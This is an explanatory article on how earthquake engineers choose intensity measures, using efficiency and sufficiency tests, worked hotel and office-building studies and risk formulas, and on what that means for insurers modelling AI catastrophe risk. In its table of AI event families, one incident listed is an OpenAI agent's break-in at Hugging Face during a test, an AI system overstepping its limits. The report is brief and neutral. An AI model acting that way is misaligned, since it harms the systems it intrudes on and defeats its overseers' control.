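# Efficiency and sufficiency as tests for choosing AI hazard intensity measures

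## What an intensity measure is and why its choice matters

An intensity measure is a number that describes how strong a hazardous event is and that analysts can use to predict the damage. They usually use wind speed for hurricanes and some measure of how hard the ground shakes at a particular place for earthquakes. The term comes from earthquake engineering, where researchers have proposed many intensity measures and developed tests for choosing among them, including efficiency and sufficiency. People who assess AI risks now face a similar choice, because several numbers might represent the strength of an AI hazard and there is no settled way to pick one.

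### The chain inside a catastrophe model

Insurers price most risks from past claims. This works for car accidents, which happen every day, but not for catastrophes, which are too rare in any one region to leave a useful record. Clark, Manghnani and Chang (2025), in *Catastrophe Risk*, a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook, trace the widespread adoption of catastrophe models to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, which made 11 insurers insolvent. These models simulate a large number of possible events and estimate the loss from each.

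Such a model has three linked parts. The first is hazard, meaning how often events of each strength occur. Modelers build a catalog of simulated events, give each one a yearly rate, and use formulas to estimate its intensity at every affected location. For a single site, this produces a hazard curve, which gives the yearly rate at which each level of the intensity measure is exceeded. For example, a level of shaking with a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years is exceeded about once every 475 years on average.

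The second link is vulnerability. For each type of building, a damage function gives the expected repair cost at each intensity as a share of the replacement cost. The last link is exposure, an inventory of where the buildings are, how they are used and what they are worth. A strong earthquake under an empty desert is not a catastrophe because there are no buildings exposed to it. The model combines the three links, applies the terms of the insurance policies and produces a curve of possible losses. From that curve, insurers read figures such as the loss with a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 chance of being exceeded in a year, and use them to decide how much reinsurance to buy.

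The intensity measure links hazard to vulnerability. In *A vector-valued ground motion intensity measure consisting of spectral acceleration and epsilon*, Baker and Cornell (2005) calculate the yearly rate of serious damage to a single building by multiplying the yearly rate of each intensity level by the chance of serious damage at that level, then adding the products. In an invented example, moderate shaking reaches a building once in 50 years and severe shaking once in 500, and the building collapses in 1 percent of the moderate cases and 30 percent of the severe ones. The yearly rate of collapse is then 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.002 × 0.30 = 0.0008, or about one collapse in 1,250 years.

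The damage half of that sum doesn't include the earthquake's magnitude, its distance, or how long the shaking lasted. Magnitude and distance were used only in the hazard half, where they helped to determine how often each intensity occurs. If the intensity measure is peak acceleration, duration wasn't used in either half. The 30 percent is an average over whichever severe shakings the engineers happened to study. If those lasted ten seconds and the ones this site will experience last a minute, the 30 percent may be badly wrong, and later steps can't correct it because the information left out of the intensity measure isn't available to them.

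### Two ways to measure shaking

The older choice for earthquakes is peak ground acceleration, the highest acceleration the ground reaches during the shaking. Engineers usually state it as a fraction or multiple of *g*, the acceleration of gravity. Anyone can read it off a recording, and it converts easily into a force a designer can plan for. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) describes it as a good index of the hazard to buildings of up to about seven stories.

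The weakness of peak ground acceleration is that it leaves out the period at which the peak came, and damage depends on how close that period is to the building's own. A building's natural period is the time it takes to swing once back and forth, roughly 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for a short building and 0.7 seconds or more for a tall one. Ground motion near that period makes the building sway further, as well-timed pushes do to a child on a swing. Motion at much shorter or much longer periods can do little damage, however violent it looks on the recording.

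Spectral acceleration corrects this. It is calculated using a model of a weight on top of a massless upright rod, with the rod's stiffness set so that the weight sways at the building's natural period. The recorded earthquake motion is applied to the base of the rod, and the highest acceleration the weight reaches is the spectral acceleration at that period. The drawback is that one recording has a separate spectral acceleration for every period, so an analyst must know something about the building before choosing among them.

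A recording from Japan shows how much the choice of intensity measure can matter. During the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 11, 2011, an instrument at Tsukidate in Miyagi prefecture recorded a peak acceleration of 2,700 centimeters per second squared, about 2.7 *g*. The damage nearby was far lighter than that peak would suggest. *Lessons from the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake Focused on Building Damage* (Motosaka, 2017) reports that a house next to the instrument was undamaged, and *Near-Surface Geophysical Profiling Near Former Location of K-NET Tsukidate Strong Motion Station* (Amrouche, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2014) reports no major damage to the wooden houses around it.

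The explanation is the period of the shaking. Motosaka compared the Tsukidate recording with one from Takatori, in the heavily damaged zone of the 1995 Kobe earthquake. The Takatori shaking was strongest at periods of one to two seconds, where the Tsukidate shaking was much weaker than at shorter periods. Motosaka also mentions questions about the Tsukidate instrument, so that recording is not enough evidence on its own, but the pattern held across the region. In *Strong Ground Motions from the Mw 9.0 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake*, Furumura, Takemura and colleagues (2011) used a network of 1,189 instruments and found accelerations as high as 1 to 2 *g*. But the one-to-two-second motion that wrecks wooden-frame houses was only a third to a half as strong as it had been near the source of the Kobe earthquake.

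Duration also matters. Bommer and Martínez-Pereira write in *Strong-Motion Parameters* that if two recordings have similar peaks and a similar mix of periods, the longer one is likely to be more destructive. But longer shaking is not always worse, as they show with two earthquakes that struck El Salvador in 1982 and 1986. The two had almost identical Arias intensity, a third measure, which reflects the total energy of the shaking, in the capital. The 1986 earthquake was far smaller, but it was close by and delivered its energy in about a tenth of the time. It did considerably more damage, a difference that Arias intensity also did not capture.

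Peak ground acceleration is still useful for identifying shaking too weak to threaten engineered structures. Bommer and Martínez-Pereira compared 391 recordings with maps of how severe the effects had been on the ground, and found that such a threat required a peak of at least 0.2 *g*. But many recordings above 0.2 *g* came from places with only light effects, so the measure predicts damage poorly above that threshold.

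Spectral acceleration is based on the response of a single weight on a rod, which cannot reproduce how a real building vibrates at several frequencies, each straining different parts of the structure. Baker and Cornell note that the effect on a simulated building varies a good deal even among recordings with the same spectral acceleration.

### Efficiency and sufficiency

Engineers use "response" to mean the outcome they want to predict, such as the sideways drift between two floors or the cost of repairs. They need a way to tell whether one intensity measure predicts the response better than another. *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions* (Luco and Cornell, 2007) treats two properties as necessary for an accurate assessment.

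An intensity measure is efficient if events with the same value produce nearly the same response. It is sufficient if, once you know its value, no other fact about the event changes the expected response.

An intensity measure can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that damage varies widely among earthquakes of equal intensity, but that the variation is unrelated to magnitude, distance or anything else about the earthquake that an engineer could look up. The measure is then inefficient but may still be sufficient. Predictions for any one earthquake will be imprecise, but they will not be biased for a site whose earthquakes happen to be large and distant. A measure is efficient but insufficient if the scatter is small but large earthquakes cause the most damage at a given intensity. A model built mainly on small earthquakes would then understate the damage at a site that faces large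 ones, and the narrow scatter might make the analyst overconfident.

An early hint suggests that spectral acceleration does better on sufficiency than peak ground measures. The USGS cites work in which the damage-prone behavior of a certain structure depended only weakly on the earthquake's magnitude and distance once spectral acceleration was known. It depended on them more strongly when a peak ground measure was used instead.

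### The search for an AI equivalent

Insurers want a catastrophe model for AI but do not yet have one. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers, risk modelers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call for AI catastrophe scenarios with the same kinds of loss figures that earthquake models produce, including the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 year losses. They write that much of what this would require has not been built. They worry that many policyholders could suffer losses at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding some AI losses and capping others at tens of millions of dollars. Waiting for more claims data will not solve the problem, because AI systems change too much from one year to the next. The report estimates that the length of task AI agents can complete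 unaided doubles about every four months.

The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2024) worked with the cyber risk firm CyberCube on a framework for measuring such losses and tested it on two hypothetical AI-assisted cyberattacks. In April 2026, CyberCube urged cyber catastrophe modelers to begin including AI. According to Insurance Times (2026), the firm found that insurers were still treating AI as a multiplier of existing risks rather than a separate risk class. Insurers would still need a measured quantity to set the size of that multiplier.

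The most developed description of AI events so far is a set of six "event families" that CyberCube (2026) released on September 1. *Machine State of Mind*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, defines each family by what goes wrong and links it to real incidents.

| Event family | What goes wrong | One of the incidents that Laux and colleagues list |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The design of the AI system creates legal exposure | Authors' lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books in its training data; $1.5 billion settlement |
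| Output generation failure | The system gives bad information to a person, who acts on it | Deloitte Australia's partial refund for a government report with invented citations |
| Automated decision failure | The system itself makes a bad decision | An OpenAI agent's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during a test |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision has physical consequences | A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot; $243 million jury award |
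| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI against people or machines | A deepfake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25.6 million |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | Part of the underlying AI technology fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 model three days after its release |

This is a list of kinds of event, like "earthquake" and "flood". Laux and colleagues give the families no frequencies, typical losses or intensity scale. The closest they come to a scale is ordering three of the families by how much privilege the AI system has, from supplying bad information, to making a bad decision, to taking a bad action in the physical world. That ordering does not look promising as a guide to the size of the loss. The lowest grade, bad information, covers both Deloitte's refund and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The middle grade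 includes both the Hugging Face break-in and an airline chatbot that promised a customer a refund that did not exist. A few hand-picked incidents cannot measure the scatter in losses within each grade, but they suggest it is large.

The exposure link is weak too. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can establish that a company uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but cannot easily establish what the company uses it for. This is like an earthquake insurer knowing that there is a building at an address but not whether it is a warehouse or a hospital.

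Several numbers could serve as the intensity measure linking hazard to vulnerability. Trout and colleagues already recommend test scores and safeguards as inputs for pricing a policy, and there are others in the wider field of AI risk. A capability index combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. Cyber benchmark scores measure how well a system finds and exploits weaknesses in software. Biology benchmark scores measure knowledge and laboratory skills that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model. An autonomy level grades how much a system does without a person deciding or approving. Safeguard strength measures how hard it is to get a system to give help that its developer wants it to refuse.

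No published study appears to have run both tests in full on any of these numbers using records of actual harm. Most of the AI candidates also describe the system at the source, as magnitude describes an earthquake, whereas engineers measure peak ground acceleration and spectral acceleration at the site, after distance and soil have affected the waves. The harm that follows from a model's use depends on the tools connected to it, its computing budget, its access and the user's skill, as well as its score. If two attackers use equally capable models and the one with better tools reliably does more damage, the capability score is not sufficient.

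## The two tests worked on a seven-story hotel

Engineers check claims like that one by building a computer model of a structure, running it through a set of recorded earthquakes, noting the response each time and fitting a line to the results. In *Structure-specific scalar intensity measures for near-source and ordinary earthquake ground motions*, Luco and Cornell did this for three buildings, using both ordinary records and records from close to the fault. The approach is still current; *Intensity Measure Selection*, a page in the guide to the Global Earthquake Model (GEM) Foundation's vulnerability software, cites their paper.

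The response in most of these studies is drift, the sideways movement of one floor relative to the floor below, divided by the height of the story. In a story three meters high, a drift of 1 percent is a sideways movement of three centimeters.

### Efficiency as a number

The fitted line relates the logarithm of the response to the logarithm of the intensity measure:

ln D = ln a + b ln IM + e

D is the response, IM is the intensity measure, and a and b are constants that come from the fit. If b is 1, doubling the intensity doubles the predicted response. The residual, e, is the gap between the line's prediction and the model building's response. Engineers use logarithms because prediction errors tend to be a percentage of the response rather than a fixed amount. Baker and Cornell checked this for drifts short of collapse and found that the logarithms follow a bell curve well.

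Engineers measure efficiency by the standard deviation of e, which they write as β. The usual estimate, which Khosravikia and Clayton (2020) give in *Updated evaluation metrics for optimal intensity measure selection*, divides the sum of the squared residuals by the number of runs minus two, then takes the square root. With a β of 0.3, about two-thirds of responses fall within a factor of 1.35 of the prediction, and with 0.6, the factor is 1.8.

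A lower β reduces the number of simulations an engineer needs. If an engineer runs n simulations with earthquakes of the same intensity, the average log response has a standard error of β/√n. Reaching a standard error of s takes about (β/s)² simulations. For s = 0.1, which estimates the typical response to within about 10 percent, a β of 0.3 requires 9 simulations and a β of 0.6 requires 36.

A measure's efficiency depends on the building. Burton (2022), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of ground motion intensity measures for structural response simulation*, ran 240 California recordings through models of five steel-framed buildings. For the drift of the one-story building, β was 0.49 with peak ground acceleration and 0.17 with spectral acceleration, so the same precision would take about 24 runs with the first and 3 with the second. For the 19-story building, the two values were much closer,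 at 0.52 and 0.44. Tall buildings vibrate at several periods at once, so the shaking at one period is a weaker guide to their response. Peak ground velocity, the highest speed the ground reaches, was more efficient than either for the 19-story building, with a β of 0.30.

Which measure is more efficient also depends on the response being predicted. When Burton predicted the highest acceleration of any floor of the 19-story building instead of its drift, peak ground acceleration had a lower β than spectral acceleration (0.40 versus 0.47). A β therefore describes one measure for one kind of building and one kind of damage, and it may not carry over to another.

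### Why the risk calculation needs sufficiency

The formal condition for sufficiency is:

p(D | IM, M, R) = p(D | IM)

M is the earthquake's magnitude and R is its distance from the site. The left side is the probability distribution of the response given the earthquake's intensity, magnitude and distance. The right side is the distribution given only the intensity.

The need for this condition comes from the risk sum in the last section. With a continuous range of intensities, that sum becomes an integral over the hazard curve:

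λ_D(d) = ∫ P(D > d | IM = x) |dλ_IM(x)|

The left side is the yearly rate at which the response exceeds a level d. On the right, λ_IM is the hazard curve, and |dλ_IM(x)| is the yearly rate of shaking with an intensity of about x. The damage term should be an average over the magnitudes and distances that produce intensity x at this site, but the engineer has only the average over the record set. If the measure is sufficient, the two averages are equal.

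Suppose instead that, at some intensity, 10 percent of magnitude 6 earthquakes and 30 percent of magnitude 7 earthquakes push a building past its drift limit. An engineer whose records are split evenly between the two will estimate the chance of exceeding the limit at 20 percent. But if magnitude 7 earthquakes cause 90 percent of the shaking episodes at that intensity at the site, the correct estimate is 28 percent. Adding more records in the same even split makes the engineer's estimate more precise but leaves it near 20 percent.

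Spectral acceleration itself can fail in this way. Baker and Cornell examined epsilon, the number of standard deviations by which a recording's spectral acceleration exceeds the average for its magnitude and distance. They scaled 40 recordings to the same spectral acceleration and ran them through a model of an older reinforced-concrete frame. Among the runs that did not end in collapse, drift was about 12 percent lower for each extra unit of epsilon (p = 0.0001). This is because a recording with a high epsilon tends to peak at the building's period and to be weaker at neighboring periods, which also affect the building. In their case, leaving epsilon out made the building look riskier than it was.

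### The residual test and its weakness

To test for sufficiency, engineers usually fit a second line to the residuals from the first, against magnitude or distance. If large earthquakes tend to lie above the first line and small ones below it, the second line will slope upward. Engineers then calculate a p-value, which is the chance of getting a slope at least that steep if there were no real relationship. The measure passes if the p-value is above a threshold, usually 0.05, though Khosravikia and Clayton note that some studies use 0.01 or 0.001. Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton, in *Ground Motion Intensity Measures for Post-Earthquake Evaluation*, describe a variant in which engineers scale every record to the same intensity and compare the responses with magnitude directly.

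The trouble is that a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as on the size of the effect. Consider a measure with a β of 0.3 and a real flaw: at equal intensity, each extra unit of magnitude raises the response by 16 percent, a slope of 0.15 in log units. Suppose that the magnitudes in the record set have a standard deviation of 0.4. The slope divided by its standard error is then roughly

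0.15 × 0.4 × √n / 0.3 = 0.2√n

With 30 records this comes to 1.1, the p-value is about 0.3, and the measure passes. With 240 records it comes to 3.1, the p-value is about 0.002, and the measure fails, although the flaw is the same size. A pass on a small sample mostly means that the engineer had too little data to see the trend, and a fail on a very large sample may reflect a trend too slight to matter.

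Scatter can also hide a flaw. With 100 records, the measure in this example has a p-value almost exactly at the 0.05 threshold. A measure with the same flaw and a β of 0.6 would have a p-value of about 0.3 and pass. An inefficient measure can therefore look more sufficient than an efficient one because its residuals are noisier. It would be more useful to report the slope with its margin of error, and then estimate how much a slope of that size would shift the risk at the site.

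Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton cite evidence that the results of sufficiency tests change with the number of ground motions. Burton's results also show how hard the tests can be to interpret. Burton sorted the 240 recordings into six intensity levels, with 10 to 80 recordings in each, and ran the test separately at each level. For drift in the nine-story building, spectral acceleration passed the test for magnitude at all six levels, while peak ground acceleration passed at none. Each passed the test for distance at three levels. In the 19-story building, spectral acceleration passed the test for magnitude at only one level.

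Burton also objects that the test detects only straight-line trends and considers one characteristic at a time, so it can miss an effect that appears only when an earthquake is both large and distant. Burton instead predicts the response twice, once from the intensity measure alone and once with a machine learning model that also uses magnitude, distance and epsilon. The closer the two predictions, the less the measure has left out. For drift, the best measure in all five buildings was spectral acceleration averaged over a range of periods.

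The two tests can also give conflicting results for real buildings. Abdelmalek-Lee and Burton applied them to 479 instrument measurements from 150 California buildings during 35 earthquakes. Peak ground acceleration was the most efficient predictor of floor acceleration but was not sufficient with respect to magnitude. For drift, peak ground velocity was the most efficient measure and was also sufficient with respect to both magnitude and distance. Most of the buildings responded almost elastically, meaning they returned to their original shape undamaged, so these results are a weak guide to severe damage.

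### What scatter does to the risk estimate

A simple formula gives the effect of β on the final answer if the hazard curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The rate of exceeding intensity x is then proportional to x^(−k). With k = 3, doubling the shaking intensity divides that rate by eight.

Let x_d be the intensity at which the fitted line predicts a response of exactly d. Without scatter, the response would exceed d whenever the intensity exceeded x_d, and the answer would be λ_IM(x_d), which the engineer could read straight off the hazard curve. With scatter, a shaking with residual e exceeds d at the intensity x_d × exp(−e/b). If e is positive, that is a lower intensity and a more common one, with a rate of λ_IM(x_d) × exp(ke/b). Averaging over a bell curve of residuals gives

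λ_D(d) = λ_IM(x_d) × exp(k²β² / 2b²)

The correction factor is always above 1 because weak shaking is much more common than strong shaking, so unexpectedly heavy damage from weak shaking happens more often than unexpectedly light damage from strong shaking. With k = 3 and b = 1, the factor is 1.5 for a β of 0.3 and 5.1 for a β of 0.6.

The true rate of damage depends on the building and the site, so a poor intensity measure does not put the building in more danger. Two sufficient measures must lead to the same rate if the engineer has the right hazard curve and damage model for each. The calculation for the less efficient one starts from a lower point on its hazard curve, and a larger correction makes up the difference.

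The final rate depends more on the damage model when β is larger. The hazard curve alone gives two-thirds of the final rate when the factor is 1.5, but only a fifth when it is 5.1. The rest depends on the estimate of β and on the assumption that the residuals follow a bell curve even far from the fitted line. If the true β is a tenth larger than the engineer's estimate, the calculated rate is too low by a factor of 1.09 when β is 0.3 and by a factor of 1.41 when β is 0.6. In the noisier case, the typical damaging event lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the fitted line, and a set of 30 records will contain only about one that far out.

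### The Van Nuys hotel

Jalayer, Beck and Zareian, in *Information-Based Relative Sufficiency of Some Alternative Ground Motion Intensity Measures*, compared eight measures on a real seven-story hotel in Van Nuys, Los Angeles. Their study shows how the two tests interact. Engineers have studied the hotel since the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. Its old reinforced-concrete frame has columns without the steel detailing that lets modern columns bend far without breaking. In the computer model, the hotel's natural period lengthwise is 1.5 seconds.

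Jalayer and colleagues ran the model through 30 real recordings, all from stiff soil and from 15 to 35 kilometers away. They used the largest drift in any story as the response, then fitted a line for each of the eight measures.

Two of the eight are familiar: peak ground acceleration and spectral acceleration at the hotel's natural period. Two more add a fact about the earthquake, pairing peak ground acceleration with magnitude and spectral acceleration with epsilon. The other four account for the hotel's second mode, a way of swaying with a shorter period. One uses the spectral accelerations at both periods, with weights that come from the fit. Another is the square root of their product, which weights them equally. A third, the elastic two-mode measure, combines the movements of two simple oscillators that always spring back. The last, which Luco and Cornell proposed, adjusts the elastic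 two-mode measure for permanent deformation.

| Intensity measure | β on the 30 records | Bits relative to spectral acceleration, 30 records | Bits relative to spectral acceleration, 2,000 simulated motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral acceleration | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak ground acceleration | 0.366 | −1.33 | −1.02 |
| Peak ground acceleration with magnitude | 0.358 | −1.28 | −0.015 |
| Spectral acceleration with epsilon | 0.146 | 0.011 | Not calculated |
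| Spectral acceleration at two periods, as a pair | 0.133 | 0.140 | 0.330 |
| Spectral acceleration at two periods, equal weights | 0.182 | −0.338 | 0.542 |
| Elastic two-mode measure | 0.133 | 0.115 | 0.560 |
| Inelastic two-mode measure | 0.395 | −1.45 | −1.62 |

Spectral acceleration is much more efficient than peak ground acceleration. For a standard error of 0.1, an engineer would need about 2 runs with spectral acceleration and 13 with peak ground acceleration. The fitted values of b are 0.82 for spectral acceleration and 0.83 for peak ground acceleration. If both hazard curves had a k of 3, the correction factors would be about 1.15 and 2.4, respectively.

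### Sufficiency in bits

The last two columns of the table give relative sufficiency, a score that Jalayer and colleagues introduced to avoid a pass-or-fail verdict. Under their definition, which is stricter than the usual one, an intensity measure is perfectly sufficient only if it gives as much information about the drift as the full recording of the ground motion. In a computer model, the full recording determines the drift exactly, so a perfectly sufficient measure would leave no scatter. Cantagallo, De Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficiency assessment of intensity measures for natural and spectral-matched ground motion records*, call this nearly impossible for a single number, because it would have to capture the shaking's strength, frequencies, duration and energy.

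It is still possible to ask which of two measures comes closer. Relative sufficiency is the average, over all the ground motions that could happen at the site, of

log₂ [ p(D | IM₂) / p(D | IM₁) ]

For each ground motion, the engineer calculates the drift and then finds the probability density each fitted line assigned to it. The ground motion counts as one bit in favor of IM₂ if the line for IM₂ assigned twice as much density as the line for IM₁, and as minus one bit if the line for IM₂ assigned half as much. A score of −1.33 for peak ground acceleration means that its line typically assigned the calculated drift about 40 percent of the density that the spectral acceleration line did.

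Jalayer and colleagues first averaged the score over the 30 recordings they had used to fit the lines. This version of the score adds almost nothing to β. When the same records are used for fitting and scoring, the mean squared residual around each line matches its own β² by construction, so the score depends only on the ratio of the two lines' scatters. For peak ground acceleration, log₂(0.1444/0.3656) is −1.34, almost exactly the published −1.33. The same calculation gives −0.34 for the equal-weight measure and −1.45 for the inelastic one, which also match the published values.

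The pairs score about 0.02 bits higher than the ratio implies because their lines have an extra coefficient and so fit the 30 records more closely. Spectral acceleration with epsilon therefore gets a slightly positive score, even though its β is slightly worse than that of spectral acceleration alone.

The version with 2,000 simulated motions is a better test. Jalayer and colleagues drew magnitudes and distances in the proportions from the site's hazard analysis, generated an artificial ground motion for each pair, and ran the hotel model again. They scored the new drifts against the lines from the original 30 recordings, so this time a line could predict them poorly. A measure would lose bits if the relationship in the 30 recordings did not hold for the earthquakes the hotel is likely to face, which is the failure that sufficiency is meant to rule out.

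The largest change was in how much magnitude added to peak ground acceleration. It added only 0.05 bits on the 30 recordings but a full bit on the simulated motions, where the score rose from −1.02 to −0.015. So peak ground acceleration is not sufficient for this hotel. One likely reason is that larger earthquakes produce relatively more of the slow shaking that affects a building with a period of 1.5 seconds.

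The standard residual test would probably have missed this. Jalayer and colleagues saw little or no trend with magnitude in the residuals for peak ground acceleration. The published scatters with and without magnitude imply a p-value of about 0.14 for the magnitude term, which passes the test comfortably. Yet the fitted coefficient was 0.625, so an extra unit of magnitude raised the drift by about 87 percent at the same peak acceleration. Thirty recordings were too few to distinguish even an effect that large from chance.

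Jalayer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that peak ground acceleration with magnitude is as informative as spectral acceleration. The pair's line has a scatter two and a half times as wide, so it could only score as well if the spectral acceleration line missed the simulated drifts by more than expected. The scores imply that the spectral acceleration line's typical error rose from 0.144 to at least 0.19. Perhaps spectral acceleration is not fully sufficient at this site either, or perhaps the artificial motions differ from real ones in a way that affects the hotel's response. The study does not separate these explanations, and Jalayer and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the probability models and the building model they chose.

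On the simulated motions, the best measures were the elastic two-mode measure and the two that combine spectral accelerations at both periods. *Analyzing the Sufficiency of Alternative Scalar and Vector Intensity Measures* (Jalayer, Beck and Zareian, 2011), the journal version of the study, also ranks measures built on the first two periods as the most informative. An engineer who had only the 30 recordings and chose by β would have ranked the equal-weight measure below plain spectral acceleration, but on the simulated motions it provided half a bit more information. It also did better than the combination with fitted weights, which suggests that weights fitted to 30 recordings do not transfer well.

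Relative sufficiency is also limited in practice because it needs responses that vary. Cantagallo and colleagues tried it on a five-story concrete building, first with 20 pairs of natural records and then with the same records after software had adjusted each one to match the spectrum in the building code. One measure was clearly the most informative with the natural records, but the adjusted records produced drifts so similar that the usual procedure could not rank the measures.

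### Why Luco and Cornell's measure did badly

The inelastic two-mode measure came last in both versions of the comparison. This is surprising because Luco and Cornell had shown that it predicts the response of frame buildings better than spectral acceleration does. The measure is the elastic two-mode measure multiplied by a ratio that represents permanent deformation. The numerator is the movement of a simple oscillator whose resistance rises to a limit and then stays constant however far the shaking pushes it. The denominator is the movement of an oscillator that always springs back.

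That suits a ductile building, one that can yield and go on carrying its load. The Van Nuys hotel, however, reaches its full strength at a drift of only 1.8 percent, and then its strength drops steeply. Jalayer and colleagues explain that the hotel therefore behaves almost elastically unless it collapses. It has no long stretch of steady yielding for the ratio to describe, so the ratio adds variation that the hotel's drift does not share. In the table, the elastic two-mode measure, which is the same measure without the ratio, has a β of 0.133. Including the ratio raises β to 0.395.

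Jalayer and colleagues also excluded from the scores 6 of the 2,000 simulated runs, in which the hotel collapsed or the calculation failed. Inelastic behavior would matter most in those runs. Their ranking therefore applies to drift in a hotel that is still standing, and a different measure might best predict which earthquakes would bring it down.

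## Whether the tests pick the measure that gives the right risk

Both tests assess how well an intensity measure predicts a building's response to individual ground motions. Owners and insurers need the yearly rate of damage, and a measure that does well on the tests could still give the wrong rate. No real building goes through enough earthquakes for engineers to check this, but they can check it on a computer model by simulating enough earthquakes to calculate the rate directly from the number that cause damage.

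### A benchmark with no intensity measure

In *The impact of the choice of intensity measure and seismic demand model* (2024), Rudman, Tubaldi and colleagues did this for a three-story steel office building with a natural period of one second. They placed it at a hypothetical site with two faults and a surrounding zone of scattered earthquakes, then simulated 100 sets of 1,000 ground motions. They measured the building's response as the drift of the top story.

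Large, nearby earthquakes are rare, so a plain random sample would contain very few of them. Rudman and colleagues instead sampled magnitudes and distances evenly and gave each motion a weight to undo the distortion. If one kind of earthquake makes up 10 percent of the sample but only 0.1 percent of real earthquakes, each example counts for a hundredth. For a single fault, the benchmark rate is then

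λ_D(d) = ν × Σ wᵢ 1(Dᵢ > d) / Σ wᵢ

Here ν is the yearly rate of earthquakes on the fault, wᵢ is the weight of motion i, and 1(Dᵢ > d) equals 1 if that motion pushed the drift past d and 0 otherwise. Adding the results for the two faults and the zone gives the total. No intensity measure appears in the sum, so a poor one can't distort it.

Rudman and colleagues then estimated the same rate in the usual way, from a hazard curve and a damage model, using 15 measures in turn. These included peak ground acceleration, spectral acceleration, Arias intensity and two measures of how long the strong shaking lasts. They combined each measure with five damage models:

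- the straight line on logarithmic axes from the last section
- a line with one bend, which allows for the steel yielding
- a random forest, which averages many decision trees
- a small neural network
- a binned model, which fits no curve at all

The binned model sorts the 1,000 motions by intensity into 50 bins of 20 and calculates the share of motions in each bin that pushed the drift past the level of interest. To score each combination, Rudman and colleagues converted the yearly rates into yearly probabilities and found the largest difference from the benchmark at any drift.

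### Four further criteria

Engineers have added other criteria to efficiency and sufficiency. One is practicality, the slope b of the fitted line. If b is low, the response hardly changes when the intensity does. Another is proficiency, the scatter divided by the slope (β/b), for which a lower value is better. Rudman and colleagues credit both criteria to Padgett and colleagues, among others.

Proficiency is directly related to risk because the correction factor from the last section, exp(k²β²/2b²), depends on β/b. For the Van Nuys hotel, β/b is 0.18 for spectral acceleration and 0.44 for peak ground acceleration.

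But practicality and proficiency both depend on how the measure grows with the shaking. If an engineer replaces peak ground acceleration with its square, the new measure carries the same information and leaves β unchanged, but its slope is half as large. It therefore looks half as practical, and its proficiency is twice as bad. The risk estimate doesn't change, because k is also halved. Arias intensity has the same disadvantage because it is built from squared acceleration, so it quadruples when the shaking doubles. Comparing slopes is fair only if the measures grow with the shaking in the same way.

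Hazard computability, which Rudman and colleagues credit to Giovenale and colleagues, is how easily an engineer can produce a hazard curve for a measure. This requires a formula that predicts the measure from facts such as magnitude, distance and soil. Without the formula, an engineer can't produce the hazard curve needed to estimate risk. Bradley, Dhakal and colleagues point out in *Prediction of spatially distributed seismic demands in specific structures* that many studies propose complicated measures that predict the response well but have no such formula.

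Hazard computability can decide the choice of measure. Padgett and colleagues (2008), in *Selection of optimal intensity measures in probabilistic seismic demand models*, compared ten measures for a class of steel-girder highway bridges with varying shapes and materials. Peak ground acceleration and spectral acceleration did best with synthetic motions, and a third measure came close with real recordings. They chose peak ground acceleration once they took hazard computability into account. The bridges have different natural periods, so spectral acceleration would require many hazard curves, while peak ground acceleration requires only one.

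The fourth criterion, from Tothong and Luco, is scaling robustness. Recordings of very strong shaking are scarce, so engineers often multiply weaker ones up to the intensity they need. A measure is robust to scaling if these scaled recordings produce the same response, on average, as natural recordings of that intensity. The responses may differ because multiplying a recording doesn't change its duration or its mix of periods, and small earthquakes usually differ from large ones in both.

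### Where the rankings part

With the straight-line model, spectral acceleration did best overall on the traditional tests. Rudman and colleagues found that it was the most efficient of the 15 measures and had the highest p-value for magnitude, though it ranked third on practicality and fifth on the p-value for distance. The four worst measures were the two durations and two based on how far the ground moves.

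Arias intensity with the binned model came closest to the benchmark. Spectral acceleration ranked fourth overall. But the best measure depended on the damage model. Cumulative absolute velocity, which adds up the shaking over the whole recording, was best with the straight-line model, and spectral acceleration was best with the bent-line model or the neural network.

The choice of damage model affected the risk estimates about as much as the choice of intensity measure. Most estimates agreed with the benchmark up to a drift of 1 to 1.5 percent, where the frame begins to yield. At larger drifts, the straight-line model overestimated the risk with every measure because it did not capture the change in the building's behavior.

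The damage model also changed the test results. Seven of the 15 measures failed the sufficiency test for distance with the straight line. With the bent line, every measure except the two durations passed for both magnitude and distance. The building and the motions were the same, so much of the apparent insufficiency came from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship rather than from the measures. The bent line also reduced β, by 36 percent for spectral acceleration and by 10 to 25 percent for most of the others.

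Rudman and colleagues then used the straight-line model to check how well each test score predicted accuracy. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the score accounts for.

| Score | R², all 15 measures | R², without the four worst |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Practicality | 0.73 | 0.003 |
| Sufficiency for magnitude (p-value) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency for distance (p-value) | 0.11 | 0.49 |

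Efficiency identified the worst measures well but was much less useful for choosing among the rest, where sufficiency was the better guide. This makes sense with 1,000 motions, because a large sample reduces the error from scatter but not the bias from an insufficient measure. But 11 measures are too few to be sure of this. The 95 percent intervals run from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for the 0.60 and from 0 to 0.7 for the 0.26.

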